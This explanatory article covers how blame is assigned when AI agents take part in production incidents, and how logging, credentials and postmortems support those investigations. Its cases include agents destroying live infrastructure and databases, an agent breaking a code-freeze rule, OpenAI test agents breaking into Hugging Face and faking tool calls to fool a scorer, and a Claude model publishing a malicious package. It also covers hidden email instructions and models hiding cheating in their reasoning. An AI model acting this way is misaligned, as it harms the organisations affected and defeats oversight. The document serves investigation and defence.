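# Disputed attribution when AI agents are implicated in production incidents

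## AI agents in production systems and the language of cause

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools, for example to run commands or change cloud servers. Many companies now let agents work on production, the live systems that customers use. An incident is an unplanned event that interrupts or damages a production system, and an outage is an incident in which a service stops working. Attribution means stating what caused an incident and what part each person, tool and design choice had in it.

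People often disagree about what caused an incident in which an AI agent took part. The company that runs the system, the firm that sold the agent, the engineer who was using it and the reporters who cover the incident tend to look at different parts of the same events, and some of them have reason to prefer one answer. They can mistakenly deny a part that AI did play, or blame AI for a failure it did not cause. The answer matters because engineers repair whatever they take to be the cause, and whoever gets the blame may have to pay for the damage. It also affects what other companies with similar agents learn from the incident. Such incidents are becoming more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than twice as many agent incidents in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

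### From a request to a changed server

A person sets a task, such as finding out why a test fails. The request goes first to the scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), scaffolding may combine the request with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and other context, such as the output of earlier commands. The model answers with text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command, query a database or contact another service. The scaffolding reads the tool call and may check it against a list of forbidden actions or ask the person to approve it. It then runs the call and returns the output to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is done.

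The model only produces text, while the scaffolding makes the changes to a server. A bad outcome can originate in either the model or the scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that leaves a bug unfixed because it never receives some of the terminal's error messages. To an outside observer, this would look like the result of a poor model.

A tool call to a protected system also needs a credential (a password, a key or a signed-in session) that identifies the caller to the server and determines what they may do. The credential is often the person's own. The incidents Wang and colleagues collected include coding agents pushing internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. In the researchers' offline reconstruction of an incident at Australian government health portals, agents entered the restricted area using the sign-in saved in the browser.

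As a result, the server's own records may show only the employee's name, and the agent gets every permission the employee has, including those the employer granted on the assumption that a person would use them with some judgment. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, meaning more access than the task needs, among the conditions that can lead to an incident. They also cite an agent that had remote command-line access to its user's computer and made changes that left the computer unusable.

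### Four ways for AI to be involved

AI involvement means any part AI had in the chain of events. It does not by itself show cause. It comes in four kinds:

- An agent acted. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran the command `terraform destroy` and removed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, one of the incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.
- AI wrote code that failed later. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes a model that changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving code between files, which created an infinite loop and crashed the system.
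- AI advised a person who acted. In one of several outages on its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.
- AI's findings prompted a change that failed. AI tools uncover security flaws, engineers hurry out patches (updates that close the flaws), and a patch takes down a service. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave this explanation of some US outages in November 2026 to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*.

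The evidence is thinnest for that last kind, where the path from AI to the failure is also longest. The pressure to patch is real. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini noted that Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. In the Reuters story that The Straits Times carried, a security executive warned that engineers install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often before full testing.

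But the same article described the causes of the outages as still unclear. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, examined nine outages between 12 and 17 November and found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching in only one, at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA was patching flaws discovered the month before in PHP, a programming language common on websites, and Hochstein does not report that AI found them. For JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks that had outages that week, he could find only a mention of a software bug in hardware on the bank's own premises. In mid-November, the case that AI-driven patches caused the banks' outages rested on statements from officials and executives and on a plausible mechanism, not on any published technical account.

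People also suspect AI in incidents where it had no part. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the US, in a week when many feared that attackers using AI were taking down critical systems. The head of the FAA later told Congress that the disruption came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Wang and colleagues found a smaller case, in which a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

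The number of incidents that "involve AI" depends on the definition used. Wang and colleagues count an event only if an agent took an action through a tool and that action caused harm or served an attacker, which excludes both Schneier's crash and Amazon's wiki advice. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is much wider. Ezell and colleagues quote it as covering events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a failed patch at a bank might well qualify.

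Surveys can use even looser language about cause. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, a company that makes debugging tools. In it, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident "linked to" AI coding tools in the previous six months. "Linked to" is the respondents' own judgment and could cover faulty code, bad advice or an agent's action, so the headline's "causes" is a stronger claim than the answers support. Of the respondents, 93% also said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. If that figure is roughly right, AI also makes causes harder to find.

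### Root causes and contributing factors

A postmortem is a written review of what happened in an incident, why it happened, and what will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers work, makes prevention the main purpose. It asks reviewers to identify the contributing causes without indicting any person or team, on the grounds that a company can fix systems and processes but cannot "fix" people.

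Many postmortems treat one cause as fundamental and call it the root cause, but many safety researchers doubt that complex failures have one. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* gives the best-known version of the argument. Hospitals, power stations and transport networks have layers of defence, such as backups, training and work rules, that stop most single faults. When a disaster does happen, several faults must have combined, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Nothing about the accident then marks one fault as the root, and Cook attributes the habit of choosing one to a "social, cultural need to blame". Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applied the argument to software engineering. On this view, a review should list contributing factors, the conditions that together produced the incident.

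In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had a standing rule against changes, but its task seemed to require a database change, it had production credentials, and its development work used the same database as the live site. If the agent had lacked the credentials, or if development had used a separate database, the same commands would not have affected the customer's data.

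Cook's argument is strong against the idea that an incident has a root cause to be discovered, but weaker against choosing one cause for a purpose. Google keeps the term, hedged as "root cause(s)". Wang and colleagues need one label per incident to sort their catalogue, so when a report names several causes, they use the one closest to the agent's decision. They label the deletion of the wrong database "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. Ezell and colleagues also place the agent's errors of understanding and decision closest to the incident, but attribute those errors to how developers built the agent and the conditions in which it ran. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on the facts of a deletion and still assign it different causes.

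### Four questions inside one dispute

Arguments over whether AI "caused" an incident usually run together four questions:

- Was AI involved?
- Would the incident have happened without it?
- Which factor is the most useful to fix?
- Who is responsible?

Good records can usually settle whether AI was involved. Whether the incident would have happened without AI is harder to determine, because the answer depends on whether the job would otherwise have been done by hand, by a script, or not at all. Amazon defended its Kiro coding tool after an outage by saying that a person *could* have made the same mistake, but that does not show that a person *would* have. If Cook is right, removing any one of several factors would have prevented the incident, so this test cannot single out one of them as the cause.

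Choosing what to fix is a practical decision based on the cost of a repair and how many future incidents it would prevent. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent deletes a database, the repair depends on whether the model was careless, the agent had too many permissions, or it misread its task. Responsibility depends on duties, contracts and who knew what, and it does not follow from the cause or the choice of repair.

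Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved in the wiki incident but called the cause "unrelated to AI", and pointed to systems that let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. That explanation is easy to defend as a view about what to repair, but much harder to accept as a view about whether the incident would have happened without the tool's advice, because by Amazon's own account the engineer was following that advice.

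Patches are different, because if AI found the flaw, then without AI there would probably have been no patch that week and no outage. Companies still have reason to look for flaws, since attackers are looking too. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology firm WanAware, told Forlini that testing and deployment safeguards "remain stuck at human speed", which makes testing the part that needs fixing. Forlini found no clear answer on who is responsible. The person who approved the patch may not have vetted it properly, the AI tool may have rated the flaw as more dangerous than it was, and managers may have pushed their teams to hurry.

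Even Schneier's one-word bug drew two remedies. According to a commenter under Schneier's post, Davi Ottenheimer, whose commentary Schneier had linked, would hold the human at the keyboard responsible, while the tool's developer would let the AI copy and paste code to make such transcription errors less likely. The commenter called both remedies fair, which is possible because Ottenheimer was discussing who was responsible and the developer was discussing how to fix the problem.

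In an invented example, an engineer at a small online shop asks an agent to delete old test databases. The agent runs under the engineer's credential, which an administrator set up years earlier with permission to delete anything, including production databases. The agent lists the databases, treats one named "orders-old" as a leftover, and deletes it, although it holds the shop's live orders.

The agent's vendor calls this user error, arguing that the shop gave a program the power to delete live data, that a narrower credential would have made the command fail harmlessly, and that a tired engineer with the same access could have done the same. The engineer calls it AI error because the request covered only test databases, and a competent colleague would have checked whether anything still used "orders-old" before deleting it.

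Both have the facts right. The vendor is explaining what the shop should fix, and is probably right that it is the credential. Changing it might take an afternoon, and would also protect the shop against bad scripts and tired engineers. The engineer is saying that the orders would have survived if a careful person had done the job instead of the agent, which is probably also true. That matters to the vendor's other customers, who cannot retrain the model and whose credentials may be just as permissive. Who should pay for the lost orders is still open, and may depend on the contract, on whether the vendor advertised the agent as safe for production, and on whether the engineer had switched off an approval step. The vendor is wrong only to add "not AI error", because an overly permissive credential is no evidence that the agent chose well.

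## What to log before anything goes wrong

In the invented case of the deleted "orders-old" database, the vendor and the engineer agreed that the agent had run the command. In a real dispute, the parties may not agree even on that. An administrator who finds a database missing will probably look first in the cloud provider's audit log, and may find only the engineer's name there. Learning more depends on what the company recorded before the incident, because nobody can recover an unsaved prompt or tool result.

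### Three groups of records

Ezell and colleagues sort the records an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

An activity log is a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls. Ezell and colleagues recommend a separate log for each component, including the model and the scaffolding's filters and parsers. In the case of the coding agent that never received some of the terminal's error messages, the errors would appear in the log of the terminal's output but not in the log of the model's input, which would show that the fault was in the scaffolding.

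System documentation includes the model's version and settings, the developer's notes on changes between versions, and the scaffolding code. With access, investigators can run the same version of the system themselves after a severe incident. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, what each one let it do, whose credentials it used, and what state the tool was in before and after.

Each record can test some explanations of an incident but not others. Ezell and colleagues match records to causes as follows, where "conditions" are those in which the agent ran and "all three" adds the agent's own errors (the questions are examples):

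| Record | Causes it can test | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | How developers built the system | Did a standing instruction call for the action? |
| Scaffolding logs | How developers built the system | Did a filter drop or alter a message? |
| Change logs, internal documents, code | How developers built the system | Did the behaviour start after an update? |
| User's prompt | Conditions | Was the request ambiguous? |
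| Web pages, files and other outside text | Conditions | Did the agent read false or hostile text? |
| Tool information | Conditions | Did the agent have more access than the task needed? |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions, time stamps and identifiers | All three | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Model version and settings, access to the model | All three | Does the same model do it again? |

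Only the last two rows concern the agent's own errors. A company that keeps prompts and permission settings but no activity log can show that a request was vague or a credential too broad, but will struggle to show that the agent misread a clear request. In the shop's case, anyone could still inspect the overly broad credential a month later, but the steps that led the agent to treat "orders-old" as a leftover would exist only in the activity log. Missing logs therefore tend to help the vendor's case.

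Ezell and colleagues tried their scheme on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from public advisories that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions and that Copilot could read the inbox. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. They wrote that investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to find out.

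### How an agent's action gets an engineer's name

The audit log that a company already has usually comes from its cloud provider. In a post on its security blog, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how a coding agent on an engineer's own computer gets access to the cloud. The steps show how the engineer's name ends up on the agent's work:

1. The engineer signs in to AWS, and the computer stores the credential.
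2. The engineer installs an agent on the same computer. A configuration file tells the agent which stored credential to use, and engineers often pick their own administrator credential.
3. The scaffolding sends the agent's deletion command to AWS with that credential.
4. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records the time, the command and the holder of the credential.

The entry is correct, since the credential belongs to the engineer, but it can look identical to one produced by the engineer's own typing. This can hide either the agent's role or a person's. An engineer who deleted a database by mistake could blame the agent, and CloudTrail alone might not be enough to disprove it. AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so timing may give a hint, but an ordinary script can do that too.

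### Labels, separate identities and delegated tokens

One remedy is to label the agent's calls. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When an agent calls AWS through an MCP server that AWS runs, the CloudTrail entry includes the server's name in a field called `invokedBy`, and callers cannot forge the mark behind this field. A company that runs its own MCP server has to write code to add similar labels, so an investigator must also trust that nobody has altered that code. For its own server, AWS also logs each tool call with the exact request parameters, a session ID and the server's version. But CloudTrail drops the prefix from tool names, so an investigator who searches it for a name copied from the agent's log may find nothing.

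CloudTrail captures the labelled calls only if the customer has turned on logging for "data events". A more serious gap is that coding agents can usually run shell commands too, and AWS warns that these go straight to the cloud on the engineer's credential, with no label. Pico reports in *AWS marked the agent traffic*, a post on a developers' site, that the label also disappears once a request passes through Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on request. A label is therefore good evidence that an agent made the call, but a missing label is very weak evidence that a person did.

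The AWS command-line program also adds a session ID to the text that identifies the program to the server. This ID may help an investigator group commands, but it does not show who issued them. Users have been able to switch it off since 31 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026).

Giving the agent its own identity closes most of these gaps. The company creates a role (a named set of permissions) for the agent alone and gives it no other credential. The agent's calls then appear under that role whether they go through an MCP server or the shell. AWS recommends such roles, mainly to limit what agents can do, but notes that the engineer chooses which role the configuration file names. If an administrator credential stays on the same computer, the agent may still be able to use it.

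If fifty engineers share one agent role, the log identifies the agent but not the person who gave it the task. Teleport, which sells access-control software, calls this an "anonymous audit trail".

Delegated tokens solve that by carrying both the agent's identity and the person's. They are short-lived credentials that a system issues to an agent on behalf of a particular person. Teleport, for example, issues a signed token containing the person's verified identity. For one of its own agent products, AWS logs the agent's calls under the agent's role and records with each call the ID of the person who initiated it. People can also authorise an agent through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting a program access to an account. In that case, AWS's CloudTrail logs the authorisation, and later calls include an identifier that links them to it.

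At the invented shop, a shortened audit entry for the deletion might look like this before any remedy:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-14T09:12:41Z",
  "eventName": "DeleteDBInstance",
  "requestParameters": { "dBInstanceIdentifier": "orders-old" },
  "userIdentity": {
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/Admin/maria"
  }
}
```

After the shop gives the agent its own role and a delegated token, the same deletion produces this:

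```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-14T09:12:41Z",
  "eventName": "DeleteDBInstance",
  "requestParameters": { "dBInstanceIdentifier": "orders-old" },
  "userIdentity": {
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/CleanupAgent/run-7f3a",
    "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "maria" }
  }
}
```

An investigator can now see that Maria started the cleanup agent and that the agent deleted the database. The run number, 7f3a, identifies the activity log for that session, which should contain her request and the agent's steps.

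When AI-written code fails later, the question is who wrote the line, and none of this helps answer it. Most teams track code with Git, which stores an author's name with each commit (a saved set of changes). Git takes that name from the settings on the machine, so by default an agent's commits carry the engineer's name. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message naming the tool as co-author, and a company can also give its agent a separate account and signing key.

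A line in a commit message is easy to remove or fake, and squashing several commits into one during a merge may lose it. It also applies to the whole commit, so if an engineer and an agent both edited a file, it does not show which of them wrote the faulty code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises teams to test whether this attribution survives review and integration. Even an imperfect label would help with a bug like the "break" that became a "continue", because investigators would know that a model had moved the code.

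Of these remedies, a separate role with the person's identity attached is probably the most useful for a company whose agents work in production, because it still works when the agent uses the shell. The provider's label also helps when the agent uses MCP. The company needs commit labels as well, because they cover a different kind of involvement.

### A common format for agent traces

Cloud audit logs record what reached the cloud, but not what the agent received or why it acted. A company needs traces from the agent to record those, and each vendor's software may name and arrange them differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that programs record about how they run, has been writing conventions for generative AI. The basic unit of a trace is a span, which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool run.

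OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines several fields directly relevant to attribution. They include the agent's ID and version, the conversation ID, and separate entries for the model the software requested and the model that answered. Other fields record the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to return the same result.

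The default settings leave out much of what an investigator would want. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, prompts, instructions, outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all opt-in. A default trace of the shop's incident would show that the agent called a database tool at 09:12, but not which database it named. OpenTelemetry makes this content opt-in because it is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, and privacy rules may restrict it. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. In a copy from April 2026, a common way to write those references was still on the project's to-do list, so each company had to devise its own.

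The format is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the AI provider, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing software to keep the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two agents in one company may record the same fact under different names. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A company that adopts the conventions now should record which version it uses.

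A record can use shared names and still miss events. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that requests a new support ticket. The ticket service creates the ticket, but the agent's process dies before it saves the reply. A transcript may then show an unanswered request, or nothing at all. Jarmak recommends separate entries for sending the request, its effect outside the system, and saving the result, so that the gap is visible. Software should also write these entries to disk promptly, because a crash can erase anything still in memory. Jarmak acknowledges that the case for such traces rests on demonstrations and design arguments, and that the research cited for them includes no controlled comparison with plain transcripts.

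### What logs miss

Even full logs can leave doubt about why an agent acted as it did. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, can help explain this. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. But they also cite research showing that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and that models penalised for writing about cheating can learn to hide it. An investigator can use a trace to decide where to look, and then check it against the tool calls. If the shop's agent wrote that nothing was using "orders-old", the log should contain a query that looked for connections to it. Without that query, the statement is not evidence that the agent checked.

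The exact model version is easy to leave out of a log because one name can refer to a series of versions. OpenTelemetry therefore separates the model requested ("gpt-4", in its example) from the model that answered ("gpt-4-0613"). OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider's name in a trace may be wrong, because some services pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere.

An update can change a model's behaviour in ways the vendor did not expect. Ezell and colleagues describe OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025, which made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A customer who had logged only "GPT-4o" would have had to work out from dates which version had answered. Vendors can also change instructions without changing the model. In May 2025, a modified system prompt led xAI's Grok chatbot to raise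 a political topic in unrelated conversations. A log of model versions alone would not have shown why.

Web pages and internal documents change too, so if a log contains only a page's address, an investigator may find different text from what the agent read. People tend to correct pages like the outdated wiki behind one of Amazon's shopping-site outages soon after an incident, and the correction removes the evidence unless the wiki keeps old versions. The safest record is the exact text the model received. For public documentation of tools, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

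Code that a person copies from a chat assistant may leave no trace in the company's systems. There is no tool call or agent credential, and the commit carries the engineer's name with no AI label. The only records may be the engineer's memory and the chat history, if the engineer's account still has it. The same is true of advice that a person reads and then follows. An investigator therefore has to ask people what they did, because a company cannot rule out AI involvement from its logs alone.

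### How long to keep the records

Vendors may hold much of the evidence, and they delete it. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers zero data retention, an agreement under which the vendor does not store the data by default. These terms change and differ between products, so the retention periods in a company's own contract are the ones to plan around.

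Thirty days of logs may be enough when an agent deletes a database and everyone notices that morning, but it is much too short when code an agent wrote in March fails in September. Under a zero-retention agreement, the vendor may have nothing to hand over even the next day, so the customer's own log may be the only copy. The agreement doesn't stop the customer from keeping a log, but companies that sign it for privacy may be reluctant to store the prompts themselves.

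They have reason to hesitate, because prompts and tool results can contain customers' data, passwords and trade secrets, and a store that holds all of them is an attractive target. Jarmak adds that stable identifiers can reveal sensitive relationships between people, agents and actions, and that a central store of traces gives whoever controls it a great deal of power to watch others. The logs that best separate an agent's acts from an engineer's also record the engineer's working day in detail. Jarmak proposes settling access, retention and redaction when designing the traces.

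Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs further investigation. The default would be longer when an incident is more likely or would do more harm, for instance when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend money from a user's account. An agent with permission to delete production data seems to need the longer period too. A company that cannot afford to keep everything could delete the full text after a few months but keep the run numbers, tool names, model versions and times for years, since these take up little space and would still show whether an agent was involved.

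Insurance may be another reason to keep logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. If insurers follow this recommendation, a company without logs could find it hard to get its claim paid.

### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its log-keeping duties are separate from its duties to report incidents. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over the "lifetime of the system". The software company Flux Point Studios takes that to mean until the system is decommissioned, even if the vendor or the database changes.

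Two other articles set minimum periods for keeping the logs. According to RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, providers (broadly, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can override the six months.

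None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Some systems may also get a grace period.

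Many agents in disputes over production incidents will probably stay outside these rules even then. A coding agent that looks after an online shop's servers does not obviously fall into any high-risk field, although one that served as a safety component of a power grid could. Article 26 also covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the vendor hosts the agent, holds the only logs and deletes them after 30 days, the deployer may, on a literal reading, have nothing it is obliged to keep.

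## Setting up the investigation and choosing who runs it

Logs rarely show why an engineer picked a certain credential or trusted an agent's answer, so an investigator depends on what people are willing to say. Software companies encourage people to speak by holding blameless postmortems, a practice they developed years before AI agents had access to production systems.

### The blameless review

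John Allspaw made the best-known case for blameless investigations in a 2012 essay for the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace. He argued that when a company punishes an engineer for a mistake, others learn to keep quiet about theirs. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, and the conditions behind the mistake stay in place. He proposed letting engineers describe their part in an incident without fear of punishment. According to Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy's engineers explain what they did, what effects it had, what they had expected and assumed, and what they think happened.

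Google's rule against blaming people in a postmortem rests on the same argument. Its book on site reliability, quoted in *Blameless Post Mortems*, tells reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and acted properly on the information they had. Where colleagues point fingers, "people will not bring issues to light for fear of punishment". Engineers are still accountable under this approach. Allspaw called its aim a "just culture", which, in the definition quoted in *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*, means balancing safety and accountability.

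The review is usually a meeting and a document. According to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, the company holds a review meeting after any significant incident whose outcome surprised its staff. They build a timeline together, draw lessons from it and recommend changes. Google's sample document, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduced in a conference talk, covers an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service after the discovery of a new sonnet. It starts with the date, authors, status, summary, impact (an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries) and root causes. It then covers how staff detected and fixed the problem, what they learned, who will make each repair, and the timeline.

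Amazon's version is called Correction of Error. The team records the impact on customers, a timeline and the relevant metrics. It then asks "why" roughly five times, each time about the previous answer, and ends with corrective actions. Amazon recommends the process to its cloud customers and, like Etsy, tells them not to use it to find someone to blame.

Investigators need to be careful with the chain of whys when an agent took part. At the invented shop, the first answer is that the agent deleted "orders-old". The team could then ask why the agent was able to delete a live database, which leads to the credential, or why it treated the database as a leftover, which leads to the model. The team should ask both questions, because pursuing only one means choosing a cause without arguing for it.

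### What an agent changes

Investigators gain nothing by assuming that a model acted reasonably, because it has no job to lose. They need to determine, among other things, whether it did the right thing with the information it had.

The engineer who ran the agent still needs protection. They may have lent it an administrator credential or switched off an approval step, and often only they can explain why. An engineer who expects punishment can easily claim that the agent acted on its own. If the company is pushing its staff to use AI, the engineer may find it safer to leave the agent out of their account. Promising not to punish the engineer reduces both temptations.

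The agent's vendor also has a stake in the finding. It loses little if the review blames broad permissions, but it could lose customers if the review finds that the model ignored an instruction. The operator, the organisation that deployed the agent, may have the opposite interest, especially if it hopes to recover its losses. Some companies are both vendor and operator. Amazon, for example, uses its own Kiro tool internally and has publicly rebutted reports about outages involving AI.

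Standard templates have no place for most of this. A company could add these fields, shown with entries for the shop:

| Field | What to write | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | An agent acted, AI wrote the code, AI advised a person, AI prompted the change, none found, or not yet checked | An agent acted |
| Model and version | The version that answered, and the version of the scaffolding | To be confirmed with the vendor |
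| Task | The exact prompt and any standing instructions | Delete old test databases |
| Permissions held | What the agent could do, on whose credential, and what the task needed | Maria's credential, which could delete any database; the task needed only test databases |
| Approvals given | Who approved which step, and what they could see at the time | None on record for the deletion; check whether the approval step was off |
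| Records | Which logs exist, who holds them, and when they expire | Activity log at the shop; the vendor's copy lasts 30 days |

The first field should be filled in on every postmortem, even when nobody suspects AI, because a blank could mean either "none found" or "not yet checked." The approvals field also applies to incidents without an agent. For AI-written code it would list the reviewer, and for an urgent patch it would list the manager who waived testing.

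### An outsider investigates: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most detailed published inquiries into agents' conduct concern security tests that went wrong in 2026. The agents broke into real systems, although they were not doing ordinary production work.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had both developed and operated the agents, and it investigated itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings. OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour separately.

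Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt took no payment for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

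The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts (complete records of single agents' runs), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. With overlap removed, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' unedited reasoning. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

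To find out what was still missing, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any investigator who has to accept records from an interested party could use a similar check. From the fuller set, the researchers also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought.

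Wijk and colleagues found that the test had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and pooled their work. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. But the impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

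The outside investigators could not weigh either factor against OpenAI's safeguards, or name the safeguards as a cause, because the agreed questions did not cover them. OpenAI's own report does. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, it shows that the company's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test and that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. Someone who read only the outside report would learn a lot about the agents but very little about the monitoring.

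Forlini also noticed that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report. Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own postmortem four weeks earlier, with code and evidence from its systems.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their investigation. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, although all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and its accounts often favored the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

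OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report other than the basic terms of the engagement. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by the substance.

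That worry is Allspaw's argument applied to a company. The argument is weaker for companies, because contracts and laws can require them to disclose what an engineer could keep quiet about.

### A developer investigates: Anthropic's four incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports Anthropic's investigation of its own models, which it began on its own initiative. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

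Anthropic had far more material than the researchers at OpenAI. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found a fourth in August, when they were assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the first scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It could also rerun its models from any point in an incident, examine their internal activity and search their training data. Outsiders can do these things only with the developer's help.

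Anthropic's view of the cause changed between July and September. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

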